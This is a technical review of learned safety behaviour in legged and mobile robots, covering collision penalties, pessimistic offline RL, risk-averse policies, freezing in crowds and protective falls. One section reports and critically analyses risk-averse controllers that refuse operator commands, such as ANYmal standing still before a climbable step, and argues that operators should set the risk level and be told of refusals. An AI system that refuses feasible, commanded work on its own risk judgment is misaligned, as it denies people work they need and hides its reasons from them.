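Engineers can penalise collisions in the same way as falls. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a Unitree Go1 quadruped to run to a goal among obstacles, and the real robot reached 3.1 m/s. The running policy loses 100 points when the robot's body, thighs or calves hit something or a foot hits an obstacle sideways. The reward for speed is 6.7 points per step at 3 m/s, so one collision cancels about 15 steps of fast running.

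Every version of the policy included this penalty, so its separate effect on speed is unknown. The closest evidence comes from varying the speed reward while keeping the penalty at 100. The table shows results from simulated runs through a dense field of eight obstacles, with speeds averaged over successful runs.

| Controller | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
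| Running policy, half the speed reward | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
| Running policy | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Running policy, double the speed reward | 73.3% | 26.1% | 0.6% | 2.55 m/s |
| Constrained policy | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Running policy with recovery policy | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |

Between the first row and the third, the speed reward quadrupled relative to the collision penalty. The robot ran 25% faster and collided two thirds more often. A heavier collision penalty would presumably slow the robot down, but these runs do not show by how much.

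The constrained policy, which used a Lagrangian method, had fewer than half as many collisions as the ordinary running policy but was 41% slower. With half the speed reward, it ran out of time in 43.5% of runs. The reward already included a penalty for standing still while far from the goal and facing away from it, but this was evidently not enough to keep the robot moving.

The system in the last row adds a network that predicts when the running policy is heading for a collision and switches control to a recovery policy. The recovery policy's alive bonus is half its maximum reward for matching a commanded speed, compared with one hundredth for the T1. This system collided least often and was only 13% slower than the running policy alone.

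Still, the last two controllers reached the goal about as often as the ordinary running policy, because most of the collisions they avoided became time-outs. Time-outs are better than collisions for the hardware and for anyone in the way.

### Staying up when the reward favours falling

A robot can also learn to avoid falls because of how someone recorded its training data. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, with no further trial and error. Recordings cannot show the result of an action nobody tried, so most offline algorithms are pessimistic and give a low value to actions that lead away from recorded situations.

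Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximises reward under the constraint that the policy stays, over the long run, within the situations that the data cover. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

Remaining in familiar situations keeps a robot upright if the recordings are skewed towards upright robots. For example, if recording stops whenever the robot falls, the longest recordings come from robots that stayed up, and a policy can remain in familiar situations only by staying up too.

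Li and colleagues tested this on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its normal reward includes its forward speed and 1 point for each step it stays up. They replaced the reward in the recordings with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the original reward. The table shows how many steps the hopper lasted, out of a maximum of 1,000, when trained with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm.

| Source of recordings | Average recording | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
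|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 22 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Medium-quality policy | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Mixture of policies | 197 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |

Under the reversed reward, every upright step loses points, so a robot learning by trial and error would do best to fall at once. But ATAC kept the hopper upright for 959 steps after training on recordings that lasted 22 steps on average. Its estimate of the total reward after leaving the recorded situations can be as low as twice the total from receiving the worst reward forever. This pessimism can therefore act as an unintended penalty for falling, large enough to outweigh the reversed reward.

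The hopper could stay up without doing the task well. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, the hopper trained on the medium-quality recordings scored 92 with the reversed reward and 85 with the true one. With the mixed recordings, reversing the reward cut the score from 102 to 48, although the hopper still stayed up for 910 steps. Those recordings contain many ways to stay upright, and the hopper needs the true reward to learn which ones are useful.

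The effect also depends on the data and the algorithm. Li and colleagues removed the moment of falling from the recordings with altered rewards, because otherwise a policy could "stay within support by falling". With the random policy's recordings and the reversed reward, two other popular algorithms did poorly: IQL lasted only 12 steps and CQL only 6. In another simulated task, the half-cheetah, episodes never end early, so long recordings are no better than short ones. CQL scored 31 on this task when trained on a random policy's recordings with the true reward, but only 1 with zero reward and −5 with the reversed one.

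Robot demonstrations often have the skew that produces this effect. As Li and colleagues point out, where mistakes are costly, people tend to collect data from competent operators or step in before a failure. A pessimistic algorithm trained on such data could avoid falls without a fall penalty and without anyone breaking robots to collect examples of falls. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from the data for 16 simulated navigation tasks and trained ATAC on the rest. It stayed within the safety limit in nine tasks, though only narrowly in one of them. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task did so in seven.

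However, changing the reward may not change the behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling data with a different reward cannot easily correct a bias in what the data cover. If no demonstration shows a humanoid kneeling or lowering itself to the floor, a pessimistic policy might avoid those movements even when they are the safest option. Adding demonstrations of them would probably work better than raising their reward. Pessimism would not necessarily protect the hardware either, since hard landings would be familiar from the data if operators routinely allowed them.

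Robots that copy demonstrations should show much less of this. A policy trained to imitate the medium-quality recordings kept the hopper upright for 541 steps, compared with almost 1,000 for ATAC with any of the altered rewards. Imitation reproduces what the demonstrator did at each moment, but does not avoid actions that later lead to unfamiliar situations.

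## Robots that refuse a command because they might fall

Ending an episode at a fall penalises falling, but training still maximises average reward, so the policy may accept an occasional fall from a manoeuvre that usually earns a high reward. Risk-averse training gives extra weight to the worst possible outcomes, so the resulting policy may avoid a manoeuvre even if its average reward is high. A legged robot trained this way can appear to disobey, for example by standing still in front of a step when the operator commands it forward.

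### Weighing the worst outcomes

In ordinary training, the second network estimates the average total reward still to come from each situation. In distributional reinforcement learning, it estimates the whole spread of possible totals, often as a list of quantiles. The 10% quantile is the total that the robot will fall short of one time in ten. Training nudges this estimate up a little whenever the actual total is above it, and down nine times as far whenever the actual total is below it. The nudges cancel out once one outcome in ten lies below the estimate.

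A risk measure then turns the spread back into a single number. A widely used one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose a robot that attempts a step gets a return of 110 if it climbs and 0 if it falls, and it falls one time in ten. Declining gives 90 for certain. Attempting is worth 99 on average, so an ordinary policy should climb. With α at 25%, the worst quarter of outcomes contains all the falls (10%) and some of the successful climbs (15%):

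CVaR = (0.10 × 0 + 0.15 × 110) / 0.25 = 66

That is less than 90, so the risk-averse policy should stay where it is.

| Share of outcomes averaged (α) | Value of attempting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99 | attempt |
| 75% | 95 | attempt |
| 50% | 88 | decline |
| 25% | 66 | decline |
| 10% | 0 | decline |

The robot's choice between obeying and refusing changes at 55%. With only two possible outcomes, averaging the worst quarter has the same effect as multiplying the chance of a fall by four. Even if the network correctly estimates a 10% chance of falling, the robot will behave as if the chance were 40%.

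CVaR ignores every outcome above the cutoff. The Wang metric, which comes from insurance pricing, keeps them all but shifts weight between them. The worst fraction τ of outcomes receives the weight

g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β sets the attitude to risk. At β = 1.5, the 10% chance of a fall gets a weight of 59%, and attempting the step is worth only about 45. At β = −1.5 the weight drops to 0.3%, which makes the policy risk-seeking.

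Neither measure changes the reward function. Training compares each action with the risk-weighted estimate instead of the average, so the robot becomes less likely to take actions that lead to situations with a small chance of a very bad outcome.

### ANYmal in front of a step

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Schneider, Frey and colleagues at ETH Zurich used the Wang metric to train an ANYmal policy with adjustable sensitivity to risk. The policy receives the risk parameter β as an extra input, and training draws a new value at random with each speed command, so an operator can change the setting while the robot is walking. The policy also receives a height map of the ground nearby, which lets it detect a step before the robot touches it.

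The researchers first steered a simulated robot around an obstacle course. With the risk-averse setting, it walked slowly and always got down a staircase with 25 cm steps, but it would not climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. With the risk-seeking setting, it always attempted the barrier and usually got over, but it fell on most trips down the stairs and often crashed in the pit.

They then commanded the real ANYmal to walk up steps 27 cm and 41 cm high at 1.2 m/s, 45 tries in all. A refusal meant that the robot did not attempt the step, and often it just stood in front of it.

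| Step | Setting | Refused | Tried and failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm | risk-averse | 25% (2) | 50% (4) | 25% (2) |
| 27 cm | neutral | 12.5% (1) | 75% (6) | 12.5% (1) |
| 27 cm | risk-seeking | 0% | 37.5% (3) | 62.5% (5) |
| 41 cm | risk-averse | 85.7% (6) | 14.3% (1) | 0% |
| 41 cm | neutral | 0% | 100% (7) | 0% |
| 41 cm | risk-seeking | 0% | 100% (7) | 0% |

The counts in brackets are inferred from the percentages, which fit eight tries per setting at 27 cm and seven at 41 cm, whereas the paper's text gives seven at 27 cm and eight at 41 cm. The sign of β is also inconsistent, since positive values are risk-averse in the text and formula, but the table labels −1.5 as risk-averse. The robot's behaviour matches the table's labels, so this is probably a notation error, but anyone who reused the method with the wrong sign would get a risk-seeking robot instead of a cautious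 one.

The difference in refusals at 41 cm is large enough to take seriously despite the small sample. If the averse and neutral settings were equally likely to refuse, a split as lopsided as six of seven against none of seven would occur in fewer than one in 200 experiments. The difference in success at 27 cm, five of eight against two of eight, is much less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

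The most striking figure, from the 41 cm step, is poor evidence that risk aversion makes a robot refuse feasible tasks, because ANYmal did not climb that step under any setting. The 27 cm step was feasible, but the robot refused it only twice with the averse setting and once with the neutral one. The simulated barrier provides better evidence, because a robot running the same policy usually climbed it with the risk-seeking setting and refused it with the averse one.

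Schneider and colleagues also tried to get cautious behaviour by changing the reward. In one baseline they multiplied the reward for matching the commanded speed by a number between 0 and 2, expecting low values to put safety first. At 0 the robot learned to stop walking, because it still received an alive bonus and penalties for torque and collisions, so moving could only lower its reward. Such a policy stands still even on flat ground, where a risk-averse policy should walk because the worst outcomes are not very bad.

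### How much caution helps

Around the same time, Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, trained a 21 kg Unitree Aliengo on the worst half of its predicted outcomes. They prioritised preventing falls, which may damage the hardware, over following speed and direction commands precisely. In simulation on flat ground, with a robot arm fixed to its back, the risk-averse robot stayed up for 99% of the episode on average, compared with 19% for an ordinary policy. On rough ground the figures were 38% and 16%. These figures don't measure whether the robot went where it was told, but another test required it to move. Walking off a 40 cm platform, the risk-averse robot landed safely in 92.7% of trials and the ordinary one in 14.4%. Risk aversion therefore appears able to make a robot more capable, as well as less likely to follow commands.

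Shi, Bai and colleagues also included rare, heavy penalties in training. For example, whenever a joint's torque exceeded 40 Nm, the robot had a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of losing 150 points. That averages 0.015 points per step, too little to affect an ordinary policy much. Averaging only the worst half of outcomes can at most double the weight of any outcome, so the penalty would still subtract no more than 0.03 points per step, compared with up to 5 points for tracking speed. Most of the improvement may therefore come from giving more weight to ordinary stumbles and falls, rather than from the rare penalties, which the researchers expected to have a strong effect on the worst outcomes.

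*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) compared policies with different levels of caution on a real Unitree Go2. The policies maximise the average return but must keep the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst outcomes, above a minimum. Each policy ran 15 times on each surface. The "grass" was artificial turf with 11 cm soccer cones hidden underneath, and success on this surface meant staying upright for 80 seconds while following commands.

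| Test | Worst 5% | Worst 25% | Ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, time taken | 18.0 s | 15.0 s | 12.0 s |
| Ramp, success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Grass, success | 85% | 60% | 55% |

The most cautious policy did best on grass but not on the ramp, where it took short steps and failed to climb in 30% of trials. When commanded to move at 1 m/s, it stopped advancing on the ramp, and it also stopped when a cone trapped its foot. The moderately cautious policy took larger steps and could clear the cones.

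Because no level of caution worked best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit added a program that chooses among the three policies during operation. It runs each one briefly, records the reward, and then favours the policy with the highest average reward plus an allowance for uncertainty, so that one bad run does not rule a policy out. Within about two minutes it settled on the ordinary policy on flat ground and the moderate one on the ramp. On grass it split its choices almost evenly between those two and stopped choosing the most cautious policy, which fell least but received less training reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that choosing by training reward is a limitation. The program also has to try the riskier policies to measure how they perform, which can make a real robot fall.

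A robot can be cautious without being slow. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) tested a wheeled robot on a 53.7 m office course. With an earlier risk-averse method, set to focus on the worst quarter of outcomes, the robot took 141 seconds in one direction and 128 in the other, while nearly every other controller took 104 to 116. With their method at the same setting, it took 107 and 114 seconds, without a collision. Each controller made only one run in each direction, so differences of a few seconds mean little.

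Choi and colleagues also compared risk aversion with simply raising the collision penalty. In simulation, with sensors that covered only the area ahead, doubling the penalty for an ordinary policy barely reduced collisions, from 1.60 to 1.58 per episode. Setting their own method to consider only the worst quarter of possible outcomes, rather than the average of all of them, cut collisions from 1.15 to 0.67 but reduced total reward by 12%. With sparse sensors covering all directions, doubling the penalty cut collisions from 1.23 to 0.81.

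A more recent approach uses predictions of danger to decide what the robot practises. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) at ANYbotics, which makes ANYmal, trained a network to predict how severe safety problems, such as leg collisions and extreme tilts, would be in the worst few percent of cases. Training then returned more often to the terrain and disturbances where those predictions were bad. The reward stayed the same, and the robot does not use the network once deployed. In 50 trips up and down a staircase, the number with a lower-leg collision fell from 33 to none. The robot completed all 50, one more than before, at practically the same speed. So a robot can learn to avoid impacts without refusing more commands, at least on obstacles it can learn to handle.

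### Freezing in crowds

A robot moving among people can stop because every path forward looks too risky. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and it predates learned policies. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a conventional planner froze more often as the crowd grew. It had many time-outs and few collisions, largely because it was not moving.

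That planner failed to find a feasible path. A robot can also stop when a path exists but its cost function penalizes that path too heavily. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) distinguishes these two cases. Its planner adds a cost around the places where it predicts people will be, and in dense crowds those areas covered much of the floor. Engineers can reduce this kind of caution by changing the costs, without replacing the planner.

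There is little direct evidence that higher collision penalties make robots with learned policies freeze. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, write that large penalties can encourage freezing, but they did not vary the penalty to test this. A collision penalty evidently does not always cause freezing, since their own policy was trained with one and was nearly stationary less than 1% of the time, even with 21 simulated pedestrians in a 3 m by 3 m space.

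Experiments that vary the strength of avoidance give mixed results. *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026) raised the weight on avoiding a marked region for simulated walkers, not robots. Compliance rose from 61% at a weight of 5 to 98.5% at 25, but at weights of 25 and above some walkers slowed or stopped near the region. *CoopUQ* (2026) trained several robots to move among people under three different collision limits. The strictest limit gave the highest success rate, with paths about 6% longer than under the loosest.

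Designers can also penalise waiting, but this shifts the danger to collisions. In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated service robot that lost 50 points for either a collision or a time-out. It timed out in at most 0.4% of episodes, but hit a pedestrian in 4.5% of episodes with five pedestrians and 17.4% of episodes with ten. The researchers think the reward for moving forward and the heavy time-out penalty discouraged waiting.

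Malmir and colleagues then added a rule that stopped the robot when a collision seemed less than a set time away. With ten pedestrians and a threshold of half a second, collisions fell slightly, to 16.4%. With a threshold of two seconds, collisions rose to 30.9% because pedestrians walked into the stationary robot, and time-outs rose to 14.0%. The simulated pedestrians steer around the robot but never slow down for it, which makes stopping look worse than it would be in a real corridor. The researchers consider a temporary stop the safer way to fail among real people.

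Other rewards rank the failures differently. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) penalises hitting a pedestrian most, followed by hitting an obstacle, running out of time and, least of all, contact that the robot could not have prevented by yielding. The robot is therefore penalised less for waiting than for pushing through. *Learning Dynamic Weight Adjustment for Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning in Crowd Navigation* (2024) deducts 150 points for a collision with a pedestrian or an obstacle at 0.4 m/s or more, but only 50 at lower speeds, because tests of the robot showed little damage at low speed.

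Better training may not remove freezing entirely. *Frozone* (2020), a method for steering around areas where the robot might get stuck, reduced freezing in moderately dense crowds, but its developers concluded that a robot could not avoid it entirely without people's cooperation.

### Who should set the risk level

ANYmal's refusals at the 41 cm step were sensible, because the robot could not climb it at any setting and trying would have risked damage for no benefit. Refusal is harder to defend when the robot has a fair chance of success and someone badly needs the result.

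A risk-averse policy guards only against losses that its return measures. In the worked example, with everything else unchanged, a risk-neutral policy would attempt the step if a successful climb were worth more than 100, while a policy that averages the worst quarter of outcomes would attempt it only if success were worth more than 150. If the robot were carrying medicine to someone who had collapsed upstairs, success might be worth far more than 150 to that person. But the walking policy receives only a speed command, which is the same in an emergency as on a routine delivery, so it would refuse both. Stopping can also do harm directly, for instance if the robot blocks a doorway that people need to get through.

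Schneider and colleagues leave the setting to an operator or a higher-level planner. They suggest the averse mode for amateurs and the full range when the robot needs all its abilities. This seems reasonable, because the operator may know how urgent the task is, while the policy has better information about footing and balance. The automatic methods do not take urgency into account. Zeng and Dixit's program follows the training reward, and Shi, Bai and colleagues switch to their averse policy when the spread of predicted returns widens.

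An operator's judgement should not be the only safeguard. An operator in a hurry may choose the risk-seeking setting every time, and a fall can injure bystanders who had no say in the choice. A planner that detects people nearby could limit how much risk the operator may select.

The predictions behind a refusal can also be wrong. The neutral ANYmal policy failed all seven of its attempts at the 41 cm step, which suggests that training in simulation had made the climb look easier than it was. The opposite error would make a robot refuse steps it could climb. Schneider and colleagues list how well predicted returns match actual ones as a question for further research.

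A refusal would do less harm if the robot reported it. An operator watching a motionless ANYmal cannot easily tell whether it has refused the step as too risky, lost its connection or broken down, and may waste time finding out. The switching controller that Shi, Bai and colleagues tested in simulation already monitors the spread of predicted returns while the robot walks. That spread could also trigger a warning, so the operator could choose another route, let the robot take more risk or send a person instead.

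## Learning to fall with the least damage

A robot that rejects risky commands falls less often, but it can still slip, trip or lose power. Once it is falling, it can control only how it lands. Engineers therefore train robots to perform protective falls, which are controlled to spare fragile or costly parts.

The idea of teaching robots to fall with less damage predates current training methods. Yun and Goswami (2014), in *Tripod Fall*, tried to stop a humanoid partway to the ground so that it would pick up less speed before the impact. Kumar, Ha and Liu (2017), in *Learning a Unified Control Policy for Safe Falling*, trained a 1.6 kg humanoid to choose which body part should touch the ground next, and scored each fall by its hardest impact alone. An ordinary reward adds up the impacts, so it would rate a fall with impacts of 15 and 1 units (16 in total) above one with two impacts of 10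 (20 in total), even though a single hard impact may be enough to crack a housing.

Meng and colleagues built SafeFall, their fall predictor and protective policy, for the Unitree G1, which is more than twenty times as heavy.

### Recognising a fall in time

Meng and colleagues produced falls by disrupting a simulated walking controller in six ways that had caused trouble on real robots: noisy sensors, pushes, slipping feet, obstacles up to 15 cm high, delays of up to 0.2 seconds, and errors in the assumed stiffness and balance of the body. Each of the 81,920 runs used one to three of these disruptions, because real falls usually have several causes.

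The predictor is a small recurrent network, which retains information from earlier readings. It uses the tilt and rotation speed of the pelvis and the position and speed of every joint to classify each moment as safe or falling. Nobody can say exactly when a stumble becomes a fall, so training uses only the first two thirds of each run, labelled safe, and the last fraction of a second before impact, labelled falling.

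The table shows how the length of the "falling" period affects the result. The last column is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the 3,000 readings the predictor takes each minute.

| Period labelled as falling | False alarms | Warning before impact | Wrong readings per stable minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s | 1.2 |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s | 1.8 |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s | 4.8 |
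| Last third of the run, no gap | 4.1% | 1.22 s | 123 |

An earlier warning gives the robot more time to turn its body, but it also raises the risk of a needless fall. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.06% could make a robot that was walking normally drop to the floor every minute or so, if one wrong reading were enough to hand over control. In practice, the errors probably cluster around bad stumbles, which were far more common in these runs than they would be on an ordinary walk. On the real G1, the predictor raised no false alarms when people pushed the robot gently enough for it to recover, though Meng and colleagues do not say how many pushes they tried.

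The predictor also works with only one walking controller. When Meng and colleagues gave the robot a different gait, they had to retrain the predictor, but the protective policy worked without changes.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) avoid this retraining by instead predicting whether the robot can still come to a standstill. They train one stopping policy for each model of robot, plus two networks that estimate whether it will succeed. None of the three depends on what the robot was doing beforehand. In simulation, the policy stopped a G1 safely from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states based on recordings of human movement. If either estimate is unfavourable, the robot falls with its motors in damping mode, where they resist movement without holding a posture. Together, the two networks wrongly predicted success for 3.89% of the stops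 that would fail.

### Putting a price on each impact

SafeFall trains its protective policy only on the period from the detection of a fall to the end of the impact, in episodes of exactly 40 steps. Unlike most training for walking, it does not end the episode when the robot falls or give a bonus for staying up, so the reward depends almost entirely on how the robot lands.

The main penalty at each step is

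(average of w · F over all parts in contact) + 0.3 · (largest w · F)

where F is the contact force on a body part beyond its own weight, and w is the part's sensitivity. The value of w is 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. Because these values reflect replacement cost as well as function, the price of parts directly affects what the robot learns.

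A force of 1,000 newtons on one shin gives a penalty of 1,300. Splitting it equally between both shins halves the penalty to 650, so the policy learns to spread the load. Just 10 newtons on a hand gives a penalty of 13,000, which makes touching the ground with a hand worse than almost any other landing. The averaging leaves a small loophole. If one shin takes the full 1,000 newtons and the other barely touches the ground, the penalty drops to 800, even though the force on the first shin hasn't changed.

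The weights differ by much more than the prices do. Head sensors can cost thousands of dollars, while one of the G1's actuators costs Unitree roughly $200 by the estimates given earlier, so the price ratio is nearer 10 or 20 to one than 1,000 to one. The rest of the difference presumably reflects how easily hands and sensors break, or a wish to prevent any contact with them.

A blow to the shell also travels through the limbs into the joints, so two further penalties apply, one when the force on a joint departs from its rated load and one when outside torque exceeds what its motor can withstand. As with the contact penalties for walking, the penalty for hitting a person is no larger than the penalty for hitting the floor with the same force.

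### How much damage it prevented

Meng and colleagues compared the policy with simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls, at starting speeds of up to 4 m/s. The table gives average peak values.

| Response to a fall | Contact force | Joint torque | Contact with head or hands | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 Nm | 99% | 426 N·s |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 Nm | 82% | 260 N·s |
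| Damping | 3,138 N | 304 Nm | 56% | 220 N·s |
| SafeFall, first training stage only | 2,768 N | 295 Nm | 43% | 370 N·s |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 Nm | 0.7% | 181 N·s |

The headline reductions, 68% in contact force and 78% in joint torque, are relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk, the worst option in the table. Damping is a fairer baseline because it is common in practice, and the reductions relative to it are still large, at 59% and 57%.

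Most of the improvement came from the second stage of training, which added falls from the recorded runs to the random starting poses and used more accurate collision shapes. Even after both stages, the peak torque on the worst-affected joint averaged 2.5 times its rated maximum. Meng and colleagues consider this acceptable because actuators can often briefly withstand three to five times their rated torque.

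They also pushed a real G1 over, made it step off a 30 cm platform and tripped it while it ran at 3 m/s. It braced with its elbows and flipped its hands up out of the way. The only force-related quantity they measured was impulse, which was 286.1 N·s, 22.1% less than the 367.1 N·s under damping. The reduction in simulation was 18%.

Impulse is force multiplied by time, and it equals the momentum the robot loses when it lands. A soft landing spreads that loss over a longer time, so it can halve the peak force while barely changing the impulse. The modest hardware result is therefore compatible with the large reductions in simulation but does not confirm them. The absolute impulse figures also look too high, since a 35 kg robot moving at 4 m/s has only 140 N·s of momentum.

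The policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. Meng and colleagues point out that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage, and that a robot would need vision to fall safely on them.

### Disagreement about what to protect

Shi and colleagues trained a protective policy that makes the same robot land differently. Their simulated tests covered 162 situations. In 144, a push of 350 to 750 newtons hit the head, torso or pelvis of a standing or walking G1 from one of eight directions. In the other 18, a motor in the left leg failed while the robot walked.

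The policy learned to prop up the body with the arms in a triangle and to spread the legs to lower the centre of mass. This produced lower contact forces than going limp, holding the default pose or continuing with the original controller. However, the joints struck their end stops somewhat harder than when the robot held its default pose, because the policy actively used some of them to resist the fall.

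The reward that produced this posture has no term for bracing, unlike the earlier one, which led the robot to ram its arms into the ground. The final version penalises contact forces, high torque and joints that hit their limits, and the policy learns a posture that keeps these penalties low. Shi and colleagues tested the policy on the real robot by pushing it over while it walked in place and switching to the falling policy by hand. They published pictures and videos of the falls but did not measure the forces on the robot.

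The two policies treat the torso and arms in nearly opposite ways. Shi and colleagues count the torso as a critical part, and their policy reduces the force on it while increasing contact at the wrists. SafeFall gives the torso its lowest weight, so in a sideways fall the robot turns to land on its torso and keeps its hands clear. What counts as the least damage depends on which parts the designers chose to protect, and either choice may be sensible, depending on whether the robot has expensive hands.

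Strauch, Müller and colleagues at Disney Research weighted each body part according to past damage to their own 16.2 kg two-legged robot (*Robot Crash Course*, 2025). The head had been damaged most, so it has a weight of 4, compared with 3 for the shoulders, 2 for the elbows and 1 for the pelvis and legs. The reward squares the weighted force, so the penalty for a blow to the head is 16 times the penalty for the same blow to a leg.

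Strauch and colleagues also measured how protecting one part affects the robot's final pose. Their policy tries to land softly and finish in a pose chosen by the user. In simulation, they raised the weight given to protecting a battery pack from 1 to 5. The 95th-percentile force on the battery dropped from 3,322 to 811 newtons, and in most falls the battery no longer hit anything. But the average error in the final joint angles rose from 18° to 24°. On hardware, a single robot fell into ten different poses without noticeable damage.

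Damage penalties do not always make this much difference. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues trained a G1 to keep its balance, fall softly and stand up again. They call this "a single instinct for self-preservation", but in this report's terms it is self-protection, because nothing in it involves resisting people. In simulation, a policy that only followed key poses from human recordings had a peak joint force of 41.9 newtons. After further training with damage penalties it was 41.0, a difference far smaller than the variation in the results. The human poses may already have provided most of the protection, since all the versions that used them landed more softly than a limp robot.

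With the finished policy, the real G1 stood up in 10 of 10 trials on a mat and 8 of 10 on a slippery surface, compared with 10 and 7 for Unitree's own controller.

Some of the same researchers then added a depth camera in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The new policy recovered from 91.3% of simulated falls across stairs, slopes and other terrain, compared with 22.1% for the older one. Without the camera, the new policy still recovered from 80.6% of falls, so much of the improvement did not come from vision. The camera also helped the robot land better. In sideways falls and diagonal falls onto stairs, the real robot without vision sometimes got up after hitting its upper body unsafely, so a high recovery rate does not prove that the falls were gentle.

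### Falls that were not necessary

A robot trained to fall safely may also fall when it could have stayed upright. Xu and colleagues used five human recordings, all of complete falls. A policy trained only on these would have treated any slight loss of balance as the start of a fall. To prevent this, they spliced the recordings, jumping from an early moment in a fall to a later one when the person was getting up and at about the same height. The resulting policy can recover from a stumble. When the researchers cut the motor torque of a real G1 for half a second, it regained its balance.

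Azulay and colleagues trained their final policy from unstable starting positions and without deliberate falls, which biases it towards staying up. For the hardware tests, they had to keep the policy off until the robot had tilted by 20°, to make sure it fell.

Fast movements leave less time to recover, but a robot may still be able to avoid falling. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave humanoids three choices during a flip: complete it, abandon it and land on the feet, or make a protective fall. At every time step, networks estimate whether completing or abandoning the flip would avoid a fall in the near future. The robot completes the flip if it can, and makes a protective fall only as a last resort.

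Each policy ran on a simulated G1 with random variation at four times its normal range. The robot succeeded in 15% of trials with the ordinary flip policy and hit its head in 62%. With the policy for abandoning the flip, it ended upright in 62% and hit its head in 17%, while with the protective fall it hit its head in only 4%. The protective fall was the best of the three at protecting the head, but a robot that always chose it would give up many chances to land on its feet.

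### Does protection make robots bolder?

A robot trained to protect itself can still take risks. Meng and colleagues argue that researchers can try more aggressive control once a failure no longer ruins the robot. Kumar and colleagues suggest that safe falling should perhaps be the first skill a humanoid learns, before running or jumping. Strauch and colleagues imagine robots that fall on purpose, in stunts or to cross extreme terrain.

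The earlier example of a robot at a gap shows why this could work. With 100 points for staying up, 5 for a successful jump and a fall penalty of 100, the jump was worth attempting only if the chance of a fall was below 2.4%. Now suppose a soft landing reduces the penalty to 20 and the robot is back on its feet after 2.4 seconds, about the average for Xu and colleagues in simulation. At fifty steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, it loses about 70 points while it is down, and the jump is worth attempting if

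p < 5 / (5 + 70 + 20) = 5.3%

The acceptable risk has more than doubled, but a policy can learn to take that extra risk only if its training episodes continue through the fall and recovery. SafeFall leaves the walking controller unchanged, so the controller is as cautious as before. Any extra risk-taking comes from the people who choose its commands and experiments. Azulay and colleagues list combining recovery with walking as future work, and none of these studies measures whether a walking policy attempts or completes more once falls do less damage.

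Keeping protection in a separate policy has a measurable advantage. Ju and colleagues also trained a single policy whose reward for the flip included the damage penalties. Their system of separate policies completed more flips and had milder head impacts, probably because a separate flip policy does not have to give up task reward to avoid damage. The interruptions should also have little effect on performance, because Ju and colleagues set the system to raise a false alarm in at most 1% of stable episodes.

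Using the robot more boldly can cancel out the savings. If protection halves the damage from each fall but the owner then accepts three times as many falls, total damage rises by half, and people nearby face three times as many falls.

### Padding, printed parts and lighter penalties

Tougher hardware can also reduce the damage from falls. Wang and colleagues covered the 42 kg PM01 robot with a material that is soft in normal use but stiffens on impact. A 12 mm layer reduced the peak force by 87% when a 5 kg weight was dropped on it from 1 m. The padded robot fell more than thirty times in a row without visible damage, while the unpadded robot broke after one or two falls. Its range of movement and motor temperatures stayed about the same with the padding on.

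| Pressure measurement | Without padding | With padding |
|---|---|---|
| Median impact pressure on the robot | 19.5 MPa | 11.3 MPa |
| Area of the robot above 10 MPa | 675 cm² | 143 cm² |
| Maximum on the floor under the torso | 122.8 MPa | 71.6 MPa |
| Maximum on a punching bag hit by the arm | 19.4 MPa | 8.0 MPa |

Padding also softens the blow to whatever the robot hits, which a policy that only chooses where to land does not do. It clearly made the researchers bolder, too. They cut the power mid-flip, sent the robot tumbling down a long staircase and dropped it from 3 m. Some of them work for EngineAI, which makes the PM01. The team has not yet tested how the material ages.

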